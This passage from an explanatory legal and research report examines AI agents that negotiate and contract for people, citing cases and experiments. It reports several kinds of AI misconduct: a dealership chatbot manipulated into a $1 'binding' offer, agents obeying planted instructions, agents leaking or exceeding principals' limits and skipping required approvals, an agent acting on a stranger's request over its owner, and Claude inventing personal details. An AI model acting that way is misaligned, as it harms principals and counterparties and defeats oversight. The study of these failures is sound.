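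The trial judge dealt with this by examining what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the programmer's knowledge was the best guide to why the software had offered that price. The Court of Appeal agreed but also considered what the programmer learned afterward, up to the moment of contract. Otherwise a programmer could discover a mistake later, leave the software running and keep the profit.

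The question was therefore whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he meant to exploit that. The judge found that he had chosen the figure mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events and had thought a trade at that price unlikely. His email didn't help Quoine because he sent it after the trades. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about the circumstances, not a term of the contract, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Quoine lost on the contract claim by four judges to one.

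The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong, as Boonen himself did. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords," and he would have let Quoine undo the trades, partly because B2C2 could return the bitcoin without harm to itself or anyone else.

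Article 8 might not have settled the case either. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but whether B2C2 "knew" this depends on whether its knowledge the next morning counts. UNCITRAL's guide specifies when to judge a party's expectations, but not when to judge the other party's knowledge of them.

### Replies that nobody wrote

Boonen typed the number 10 into his program, so a court could ask him why. Nobody typed $5,000 into the piano buyer's assistant.

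This matters less if the seller is human. The court can then ask what the seller knew when the $5,000 message arrived, without needing to know why the software sent it. The woman would still have to show that she was mistaken about a term of the contract. If she set a $900 limit and the software ignored it, her case is like that of a shop that advertises the wrong price. If she set no limit and trusted the software to work sensibly, the seller could argue that she is like Quoine's customers, who wrongly assumed that a system would work.

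The programmer test fails when the seller also uses a delegate. Low and Mik, two commentators quoted in Quoine, had warned that people who trade through algorithms could become immune to claims of mistake, because they never know that a contract is being made. The court responded by looking at what the programmer knew. But the engineers who trained a general-purpose model never thought about this piano, so on a strict version of the test, nobody on the seller's side would know of the buyer's mistake, and the seller would again be immune.

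Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, argues that the Court of Appeal left a gap for non-deterministic AI. Tan's definition covers systems that keep learning after release and so may respond differently to the same input. It excludes a neural network whose settings are fixed before release, since in theory that network gives the same output each time. But repeatable output doesn't help much with the programmer test, because a fixed network might agree to $5,000 every time without anyone having foreseen it.

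The seller's own instructions are a better substitute for the program. An instruction like "Accept anything over $1,000, and if someone bids something crazy, close the deal before they notice" is good evidence that the seller meant to exploit mistakes. The Court of Appeal's extended period also helps, because it includes the knowledge of whoever runs the software. A seller who watches a buyer's assistant malfunction and leaves their own assistant switched on shouldn't be able to claim they didn't know about the mistake.

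Most sellers will give no such instruction and won't be watching. Mance's test is therefore more workable for AI delegates, since it doesn't depend on finding an author for the reply. But it makes deals less certain, because people could reopen them afterward. The majority thought that traders who had chosen automated trading, and hadn't bargained for a chance to review the results, should accept them. That argument is persuasive for professional market-makers but much less so for two people haggling over a piano.

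Another theory would give the woman very little protection. Gilbert + Tobin describe an argument by a commentator named Oliver that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Courts would then never have to work out what the software "believed". But few people who switch on a shopping assistant mean to accept any terms it proposes, and a seller who receives a $5,000 bid for a $1,200 piano has no good reason to think this buyer did.

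English law is also unsettled. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought the rules on one-sided mistakes might need adapting where computers agree contracts autonomously, but left that to the courts.

### The one-dollar Tahoe and the unanswered complaints

In 2023, the car dealership Chevrolet of Watsonville used a customer-service chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. Chris Bakke told it to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer with "no takesies backsies", according to the AI Incident Database. It then agreed to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. *Chevy Dealer Chatbot Sells $80k Tahoe for $1* reports that the list price started at about $60,000 and that the dealership didn't honour the deal. The evidence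 for the exchange is screenshots, and the dealer dropped the chatbot, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*.

Bakke would almost certainly have lost in court. Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024), in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, see almost no chance that a court would enforce an agreement a customer got by telling the chatbot to agree. They compare it with Leonard v. Pepsico (1999), in which a man sued for a Harrier jet shown in a soft-drink advert and lost because the offer was too outrageous for a reasonable person to take seriously.

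They are less sure what would happen if a customer had offered the full sticker price and the chatbot had accepted. That would depend on what the dealership had told people the chatbot was for. If the dealership had presented it as a way to buy cars, a malfunction might be no excuse unless a customer could reasonably see that something was wrong. A mistaken "sale" at $58,000 would therefore be much riskier for the dealer than one at $1.

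A believable statement can also fail to bind if it is too vague or if nobody acted on it. In Smith v. Substack, which a federal court in California decided in December 2024, Smith had sent the publishing platform Substack 20 to 30 complaints and queries about a blog that criticised him, and got no reply. He then asked the chatbot on its support page whether Substack responded to complaints, and it answered, "Yes, we respond to all complaints." Substack still didn't respond, and Smith sued for promissory estoppel, a claim that can make a promise enforceable without a contract if someone relied on it to their detriment.

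The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* reproduces much of the ruling. Judge Alex Tse held that the promise was too indefinite because the chatbot never said how or when Substack would respond. Smith's complaint also didn't describe anything he had done, given up or spent because of the chatbot's answers. He later said he had filed a police complaint and then closed it, but Tse didn't consider this a substantial effort, and some of the chatbot's answers came after the filing. Tse dismissed the claim for good.

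Neither ground depended on the speaker being software, so a claim based on a human helpdesk worker's "we reply to everyone" would also have failed. Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, had given Moffatt a specific 90-day rule, and Moffatt bought tickets because of it.

### Typing errors under American law

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a rule for people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's software. Suppose the piano seller means to type $950 but types $95, and the woman's assistant accepts at once. The seller can cancel if the assistant gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the woman promptly that they made an error and didn't intend to be bound, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't contract out of this rule. If the assistant had asked the seller to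 confirm the $95 price before accepting, the rule wouldn't apply, and the seller would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Some commentators read the section as also protecting the AI's own user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that individuals may avoid transactions their AI made if they had no chance to correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) similarly advises companies that provide such systems to let customers review a transaction before it becomes final.

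The advice about review screens is sensible, but the legal reading is doubtful. The section covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". Under the official comment, an error by the software itself falls under other rules, usually the law of mistake. The woman could argue that her assistant is really Meta's software and that she made an error in instructing it. But if that argument succeeded, the seller would lose the sale because there was no confirmation screen, which only Meta could have built.

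### Defining "unexpected" in a contract

Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle in advance which mistakes count. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, have drafted terms for this purpose in a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the Institute's governing bodies haven't approved. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

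- Option A covers an action outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system.
- Option B covers an action that it wasn't reasonable for the parties to expect, given the kind of system and its purposes under the contract.
- Option C covers an action that departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract.

Suppose a manufacturer and a steel supplier agree that their delegates may place and accept orders of up to 500 tonnes. The manufacturer limits its own delegate to 200 tonnes, but the delegate orders 300. Under Option A, the order is within the contract, so the manufacturer has to take the steel. Option B probably gives the same result if the manufacturer's orders often reach 300 tonnes, but might not if it has never bought more than 50. Under Option C, the order is unexpected because it exceeded the manufacturer's own limit.

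None of the three definitions requires the supplier to have known that anything was wrong, which is a considerable change from Article 8. Under Option A, the supplier can at least check an order against the contract. Under Option C, it could bear the loss from a limit it has never seen, so a supplier who agrees to that definition should ask what the settings are.

The draft also contains several versions of what happens next. In the simplest, the user isn't bound by an unexpected outcome. In another, the user must object promptly or remain bound, so the manufacturer can't wait to see whether steel gets cheaper before objecting.

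### Disclaimers and announced limits

Most people who deal with a delegate have no framework contract with its principal. In those cases, the principal's protection is usually notice, meaning information that reaches the third party before they rely on what the delegate says.

"AI can make mistakes" is weak notice. It applies equally to every sentence the delegate produces, so the seller can't tell which ones to doubt, and a woman who sends software to haggle can't expect the seller to disregard every price it gives. "This assistant can discuss the price, but only I can accept one" is much stronger. A seller who has read that can't reasonably treat the assistant's "yes" as final, and the woman can give this notice without revealing that she would pay up to $900.

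Helms and colleagues recommend that companies say expressly that a chatbot can't bind them to a contract. They also suggest making customers acknowledge, before the chat starts, that the chatbot may give false answers, though they concede that such warnings can undermine the point of having one. A company also has to act consistently with its notice, because customers will have good reason to stop believing it if the company regularly honours prices that its chatbot "can't agree".

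A limit that the principal keeps private doesn't defeat apparent authority, as Edison's record company found, because a fact the third party has no way of learning can't make their belief in the agent's authority unreasonable. This is a sensible way to allocate the risk, since the principal can announce the limit in one sentence.

Notice matters for tools as well as for human agents. Helms and colleagues describe an example from the Restatement in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop, and the shopkeeper bills the owner. The dog then starts making trips on its own. The owner has to pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper had no notice that the dog was acting without instructions. If the owner had told the shop to serve the dog only on Fridays, the shopkeeper would have had a weak claim to payment for beer the dog fetched on a Tuesday.

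The delegate can also give this notice itself, since a seller who has read "I can't go above $900" can't reasonably believe there is no limit. If the delegate writes an hour later, "She's raised my limit to $950", the seller's position is less certain, because under agency law that is only the delegate's own claim, whereas under the strict instrument rule it is a message from the woman. A careful seller would ask her directly whether she has raised the limit.

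## How well AI systems know and follow their principals' wishes

If the piano buyer never set a limit, her assistant arrived at $950 by guessing what she would pay. If she set a limit of $900, it lost track of the limit or ignored it. Predicting what a person wants and following her instructions are different abilities, and a system can have one without the other. An assistant might predict a person's tastes very well and still overspend, or keep strictly to a budget while buying things its principal doesn't want.

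### Predicting a person's answers

Most research on prediction comes from social scientists, who would like to survey simulated people because surveying real people is slow and expensive. Their simulation, which they call a "digital twin", is a language model given information about a real person and instructed to answer as that person would. Clones of executives work in much the same way, but use podcasts and memos instead of survey answers.

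*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey (a standard survey of American attitudes), and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. People are not perfectly consistent, so a simulation should not be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does.

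The 2024 version became known for one number: its simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The current revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, whose answers the researchers withheld from the model, the results were:

| Source of the answer | Match with the person's original answer |
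|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everybody the most common answer would score 59.3%. With the personal information, the model scored 72.8%, about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to people's own consistency of 79.5%. Some of this gain came from looking up answers, since people had stated the answer to about one question in ten in their interviews. The interviews also gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss.

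The economic games are closer to a delegate's work, because participants had to decide how much money to share with someone or risk on them. Here the interviews and surveys didn't improve the model's predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.29 when it had both, and 0.27 when it had only demographics. Guessing the sample's average for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is involved. A delegate could therefore have read everything its principal ever wrote and still predict her generosity to a piano seller no better than by guessing the average.

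*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a second large dataset. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four sessions. The researchers gave most of the answers to GPT-4.1-mini and had it predict the rest, which came from behavioural experiments and a study of what people would buy at various prices. It scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people's own repeat answers and 59.2% for random guessing. Changing the model or how the information was presented made little difference.

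That average includes some very large errors. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but itself kills 5%. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. If the twins had filled in consent forms for these people, they would have consented for more than 800 who had refused.

### Questions the person has never answered

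A delegate will often face questions its principal has never discussed. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested this by inviting people from the Twin-2K-500 sample back for 19 new studies, with 1,784 participants and 164 measured outcomes. The new questions included whether they would apply for a particular job, share a particular article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. Each participant's AI twin ran on GPT-4.1 and had that person's answers to all the original Twin-2K-500 questions.

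The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%. The same model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only demographics, and the gap between that last score and the full twins' could easily be chance. Adding hundreds of answers about someone's personality, finances and reasoning therefore barely improved accuracy.

They helped more with telling people apart. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relationship. Demographics alone gave about 0.15. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 with the correlation between height and intelligence, which is real but too weak to be a good way of judging individuals. They also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, but the highest correlation from any setup was 0.23, from GPT-4.1.

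The Columbia results are a good deal worse than Park and colleagues'. The model may be part of the reason, since Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any model the Columbia team used. In the Columbia study, the full twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the reverse with Opus 5.5. Their best simulations matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. The type of question probably matters as well. Park and colleagues' survey asked about religion, work and politics, which the interviews had also covered in a general way, whereas the Columbia team deliberately asked about new subjects. The interviews also didn't help even Opus 5.5 with the games.

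The two studies agree on the main point, that information about a person helps most with questions close to something they have already talked about. I would be more cautious about this if it rested on one study.

 A negotiation can move past that point within a couple of messages.

### Sounding like someone and knowing what they would decide

An AI delegate can get a high average score while knowing almost nothing about the individual. The Columbia team measures accuracy as 100% minus the average error as a share of the whole scale. On a scale of piano prices from $0 to $2,000, an accuracy of 75% would mean missing a buyer's true limit by $500 on average. Correlation doesn't detect a constant error. A delegate that estimated every buyer's limit exactly $200 too high would have a perfect correlation, but it could overspend for all of them.

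Averages are especially misleading for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait. They often gave answers close to the middle for people at the extremes too, and longer writing samples didn't reliably help. The study used older models (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), so newer ones may do better. Still, people who commission clones of themselves are probably not average, and a clone that drifts towards the middle will get their distinctive traits wrong.

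Style is even weaker evidence that a model knows a person's wishes, because the model can adopt a style from a single instruction. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude traded second-hand goods for employees, a participant called Rowan asked Claude to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". Claude did so throughout, but that gave no indication of what Rowan would pay for a bike. Using a chief executive's favourite phrases likewise doesn't show that a clone knows what the executive wants, though this is harder to notice because the phrases are real.

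Even a person's own statements about what they will do can mislead. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people played a repeated game in which they could talk to an AI partner before choosing whether to cooperate. Eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) then predicted each choice. When people had announced a choice, seeing the conversation improved the predictions if they kept their word and worsened them if they broke it, so it made little difference overall. People also cooperated more with an agreeable partner than with an extraverted one, but the models' predictions barely changed. The piano buyer may likewise pay $950 to a seller she likes and walk away from one she doesn't.

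Correctly guessing what a principal wants doesn't give an assistant permission to act on it, because actual authority depends on what the principal has said or shown. If the assistant infers from a principal's age and postcode that she would pay $950, its forecast may be good, but she has given it no instruction about price.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to separate cases where a user's stated preferences settle what to do from cases where they don't. A delegate built on such a model may act without authorisation and present the action as what the user wanted. Clear instructions help considerably. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), models had to recommend an option to people whose ratings conflicted. The models overwhelmingly let the users choose how to combine the ratings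 when the instructions left that choice to them, and made it themselves when the instructions delegated it. One sentence about who decides may therefore help more than a long description of the principal's tastes, though the delegate also needs a rule for what to do when it has doubts.

### Standing in at a meeting

A stand-in that answers questions at a meeting has to do all of this at conversational speed. A colleague asks whether the absent manager's team can take on a project by March, and everyone waits. (An avatar avoids the problem, because it can't answer.)

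The Columbia results give some reason to expect that twins will agree too often. Twins matched their people less well on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and seemed to lean towards that answer. In a meeting, the acceptable answer is often to agree. This is an inference from questionnaires, since Peng and colleagues didn't test twins in meetings. A real manager under the same social pressure might also say yes, but the manager would know about the two people leaving in February.

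A test of AI stand-ins for meetings would need to compare their answers with what the absent person would have said after hearing the same discussion. A fluent summary of the person's known views wouldn't be enough, because colleagues mostly ask for decisions on issues that have just come up.

### Keeping to instructions while bargaining

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, an experiment called Project Vend. According to press reports that Desai and Riedl collect, people persuaded Claude to sell items at a loss, and it turned down an offer with a 567% markup and stocked up on tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for snacks and drinks.

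Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied bargaining more systematically. They had nine models haggle with each other over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The buyer had a budget and an instruction to get the lowest price, and the seller knew the wholesale cost and had an instruction not to go below it. The researchers repeated each negotiation with five budgets, from 80% of wholesale to 120% of retail. (Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, from the same year, is another simulated market for studying buyers and sellers that both use AI.)

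Some buyers exceeded their budgets, and some sellers accepted less than the goods had cost. Some buyers even paid more than the retail price, though both sides knew that price. Other buyers and sellers kept bargaining without reaching a deal.

Buyers with large budgets also settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, despite the instruction to pay as little as possible. When someone gives a delegate a limit, like the woman's $900, they mean the most they would ever pay, but the software may treat it as money to spend.

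The choice of model also affected the price, and the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

In Project Deal, a later Anthropic experiment in December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. Each had $100 to spend. Claude then traded for them on Slack for a week without anyone approving the deals. In the market whose deals were carried out, Claude made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

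To compare models, Anthropic also ran three more markets in parallel with the first. In two of the four, it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, compared with an average price of about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, though the people buying and selling were the same.

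Instructions about bargaining style mattered much less. Some participants asked for hard bargaining and others for kindness to colleagues, but aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic controlled for the prices people asked for in their interviews. A principal who writes "negotiate hard" may therefore change the tone of the messages more than the result.

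Claude also made things up. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, it apologised for a slow reply and said it had been moving into a new place and now had a "conversation-starting chair situation". This invention did no harm, but a delegate selling a piano could just as easily invent a repair history, which would be a representation of fact.

### Leaked limits and missing approvals

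*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether an AI delegate stays within its instructions, which price and deal counts can't show. The test is based on duties that agency law imposes on human agents, and it uses 1,764 simulated negotiations over things like refunds, medical bills, rent deposits and used goods.

The delegate's mandate has two thresholds. For example, someone selling a piano might let the delegate accept $1,000 or more by itself, require it to ask about anything between $900 and $1,000, and forbid it to go below $900. A simulated principal answers when asked, and in 30% of situations tightens the limit partway through. The other side follows a fixed script, which sometimes includes tricks. The delegate succeeds if it reaches an acceptable deal where one exists, or walks away where none does, without crossing the limit, skipping a required approval or revealing confidential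 information.

Liu ran 17 open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 on 1,435 of these negotiations. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, with Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B the best. A simple program that followed careful fixed rules managed 92%, so most of the failures weren't the fault of impossible scenarios. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach. The rates varied widely by model and type of failure:

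- Models told the other side their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations.
- They agreed to terms beyond the limit in 1% to 26%.
- They accepted a deal or shared a document without a required approval in 2% to 23%.
- When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, such as a fake "compliance check" asking for a passport number, they followed it in 5% to 57% of cases.

Nearly all of the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one case, Gemma-4-26B-A4B was seeking a credit on an internet bill and told the company that the client would complain to the regulator unless she got at least $145, and the company paid that amount.

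Of the agreements reached after the principal had tightened the limit, 13% satisfied only the old limit. A delegate that asks for approval can also undermine it by asking the principal to approve an amount that the other side hasn't offered. Most models did this in no more than 7% of negotiations, but gpt-oss-20b did it in 27%.

Liu also measured the loss from revealing a limit. The careful program captured 70% of the available gain for its principal. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the principal's gain fell to zero. This is close to a worst case, because the scripted opponent always exploits what it learns and current AI negotiators often don't, but it shows how much a principal can lose when a delegate announces "I can agree to anything up to $900".

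Liu tested a software check on binding steps with only one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The check stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't significantly raise the overall success rate, because the model kept revealing limits and other secrets in its messages. Adding a checklist of duties to the instructions didn't help significantly either.

These percentages don't apply directly to products like Dots or Muse, because Liu tested no leading commercial models and ran the open ones with step-by-step reasoning off or set low. The ranking of the failures is more informative than the exact percentages, especially the finding that staying within a limit and keeping it secret are such different skills.

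A delegate may recognise that it needs approval and still not seek it. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which a stranger asked an AI agent to do something with its owner's files. The agent recognised that it should consult the owner first, but did what the stranger wanted anyway.

### What newer models have improved

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested supply-chain bargaining and found that stronger models created more value and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave their own side worse off than no deal. Overall, the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible value. But they were slow, and after accounting for value lost to delay, they realised only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for an ideal bargainer. The advantage of stronger models, here and in the other experiments, suggests that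 better models can largely avoid selling at a loss, as happened in Project Vend.

Getting good value for a concession has proved harder. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models could accurately work out what the other side wanted, but often gave it away for little in return. Opening offers influenced the final terms more than either side's priorities did. Requiring the models to state what they should get in return for each concession made individual messages look shrewder but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

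AI systems show less sign of progress on staying within their authority. Larger models tended to succeed more often within the two model families that Liu compared, but the trend could be due to chance, and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma did slightly better than the 31-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the largest model in the test, succeeded 38% of the time. Current commercial models may well do much better, but a good record on price wouldn't establish that they stay within their authority.

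Prediction has improved unevenly. Using interviews alone, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted people's survey answers about 87% as accurately as people reproduced their own, compared with 85% in the 2024 version. This comparison is rough because the analysis changed along with the model. Adding survey answers raised the figure to about 92%. In the economic games, both Opus 5.5 and a model that Park and colleagues trained specially for the task still tended to make simulated people too rational.

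### Whether principals would endorse the result

None of these experiments directly measured whether a principal would have agreed to a commitment if shown it before it was sent. Liu's simulated principal approves any offer that meets its limit, but real people often turn down offers within their limits. The woman might have $900 to spend and still refuse an $850 piano because it won't fit up the stairs. Zhu and colleagues' study represented the buyer only as a budget, and nobody in the twin studies was bound by their twin's answers.

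Project Deal comes closest, since its participants had to hand over their belongings. They were broadly satisfied and rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers from an AI company, were spending money that Anthropic had given them, and had agreed in advance that the deals would go ahead.

They were also poor judges of how well the software had represented them. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, although Haiku's principals had got worse prices. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A principal's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a delegate did its job, particularly when the principal can't see what a better one would have achieved.

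One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase matched his taste very closely and would have passed a test that checked only the budget and the price, but Anthropic concedes that a human probably wouldn't have made it.

A better experiment would stop the delegate just before each commitment, show the principal the conversation so far, and ask what they would do. Researchers could then compare the answer with the message the delegate was about to send. They would also need to record commitments the delegate failed to recognise, such as "Friday works", because a principal who sees only the messages flagged for approval would never be asked about them.

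## Flagging uncertainty and deciding when to ask

A delegate rarely knows for certain whether its principal would agree to something. It can commit her anyway, ask her first, or give the other side an answer that leaves her free to refuse. People who act for others often face the same choice, and agency law has a standard for making it.

### Reading instructions as the principal would

Section 2.02 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), covers how an agent should interpret instructions. If the agent knows what the principal meant, the agent should follow that meaning. If not, the agent should interpret the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances and the agent's duty to put the principal first. For example, if the piano buyer's friend knows that she wants a piano that will fit up her stairs, the friend can't buy a concert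 grand just because she only asked for a good piano.

The authority that an instruction implies has limits. In one of the exercises, a man hires someone to buy first-edition gaming books, and the seller, his enemy from school, adds a clause that would send the man's old bullying claims to arbitration. The hired buyer has authority to sign a contract for the books, but not one with that clause. In Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina (2018), a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. A delegate that fills in forms will often encounter such clauses, and permission to buy something doesn't necessarily cover every term on the form.

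According to an official comment that Desai and Riedl quote, an agent still has to decide what to do when it acts, however detailed its instructions. If the principal said in March to accept any price under $45 and the market price has since halved, the agent should doubt that she still means it. DeMott (2014), in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*, treats interpreting instructions as part of the agent's duty of loyalty, so the principal's present wishes matter more than the wording of an old message. A principal who grants wide discretion takes a risk, because the agent's reasonable choices bind her even if she later regrets them.

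If an instruction is unclear and the agent can ask, the agent should ask. Actual authority requires a reasonable belief that the principal consents. An agent who noticed two plausible meanings and could have called the principal, but picked one without asking, will struggle to show that the belief was reasonable. The same choice is easier to defend if the principal was on a plane and the matter couldn't wait.

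Section 2.02 is a sensible standard for designers, although it doesn't apply directly to software, which isn't an agent in law. It is also quite demanding, because a delegate has to notice that an instruction is unclear before it can ask.

### Doubts about facts, wishes and authority

Suppose a supplier asks an executive's delegate for a price lock. The company would buy 40,000 units over the next year at a fixed $41 each, and the supplier wants an answer today. The delegate might be unsure whether the company has room to store the goods, whether the executive wants a fixed price, or whether it may sign a year-long contract at all. A single confidence score would blur these doubts together, although they need different treatment:

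| What the delegate doubts | Where to find the answer | What to tell the supplier meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company can store the goods | Stock records or the warehouse manager | "I'm checking our storage and can't confirm the quantity yet." |
| Whether the executive wants a fixed price | The executive | "She has your offer. I don't have her decision." |
| Whether the delegate may agree to a year-long contract | The mandate, or someone with power to change it | "I can't agree to this. It needs her signature." |

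Asking the executive about storage wastes her time if the delegate can look up the answer. Searching her old emails won't settle whether the delegate may sign, because a good guess about her wishes doesn't give the delegate authority.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a set-up in which the model produces its reasoning, an action and several separate uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 at each step. A designer could use such scores to stop the delegate whenever its uncertainty about its authority is too high, even if it is sure of everything else.

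The best time to ask also varies. Desai and Riedl distinguish asking about the scope of authority, which a system can do when it receives the task, from asking for confirmation just before it acts. The executive is already paying attention when she assigns the task, so a question like "May I agree to anything longer than three months?" barely interrupts her. But she can't approve the supplier's terms until the supplier has proposed them.

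### A rule for when to ask

Even when the delegate has authority to decide, it has to judge whether deciding alone is worth the risk. Let *p* be the probability that the executive would endorse the price lock, *L* the company's loss if she wouldn't, and *c* the cost of asking her. Suppose for now that her answer settles the matter.

If the delegate commits at once, the expected loss from a mistaken commitment is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, it avoids that loss but pays *c*. Either way the company gets a price lock that the executive does want, so that benefit drops out of the comparison. Committing at once is better only when

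(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose the delegate puts *p* at 0.95. The executive might refuse because she expects the market price to fall by $5 a unit. On 40,000 units, the lock would then cost the company $200,000, which is *L*. Asking costs $2,000, which covers her time and the risk that the supplier withdraws the offer while it waits. The expected loss from committing is 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000, five times the cost of asking, so the delegate should ask. Committing would make sense only if *p* were above 0.99.

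A 95% chance of being right is too low for this deal, though it would be enough for a smaller one. If *L* were $20,000 and nothing else changed, the expected loss would be $1,000 and the delegate should go ahead.

The rule assumes that the delegate's 95% is accurate. Suppose the delegate reports 99.5% in cases where executives endorse its choice 95% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of $1,000 and commits without asking, but the true expected loss is $10,000. Asking would have cost $2,000, so the company is $8,000 worse off on average. The opposite error costs less here. A delegate that reports 95% when the true figure is 99.5% spends $2,000 on asking to avoid an expected loss of $1,000, which leaves the company $1,000 worse off on average.

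A short record of good decisions can't establish that a delegate is reliable enough. A delegate that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 decisions in a row right (0.95 to the power of 20). Since personal information predicts people's answers to new questions so poorly, a *p* above 0.99 will usually have to come from an explicit instruction.

The rule also leaves out the supplier's losses. If the executive could easily escape the contract, *L* might be only $20,000, and the delegate would commit. But the supplier might have turned away another customer and lost $150,000. A 5% chance of that adds $7,500 to the company's own expected loss of $1,000, and the $8,500 total is well over the $2,000 cost of asking. Software, which gives no warranty of authority, won't count the supplier's loss unless someone designs it to.

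If the principal is unreachable, following the rule can lead the delegate to exceed its authority. Suppose the executive is on a nine-hour flight, the offer expires in an hour, and the lock is worth $90,000 to the company if she would want it. Committing then has an expected value of 0.95 × $90,000 − $10,000 = $75,500, while declining is worth nothing. But if her instructions don't cover a year-long contract, the delegate has no authority to agree to one, even when it can't reach her. It should ask the supplier for more time or find a colleague who has the authority, and otherwise let the offer lapse. Principals can avoid much of this problem by saying in advance what the delegate should do when it can't reach them.

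### The off-switch game

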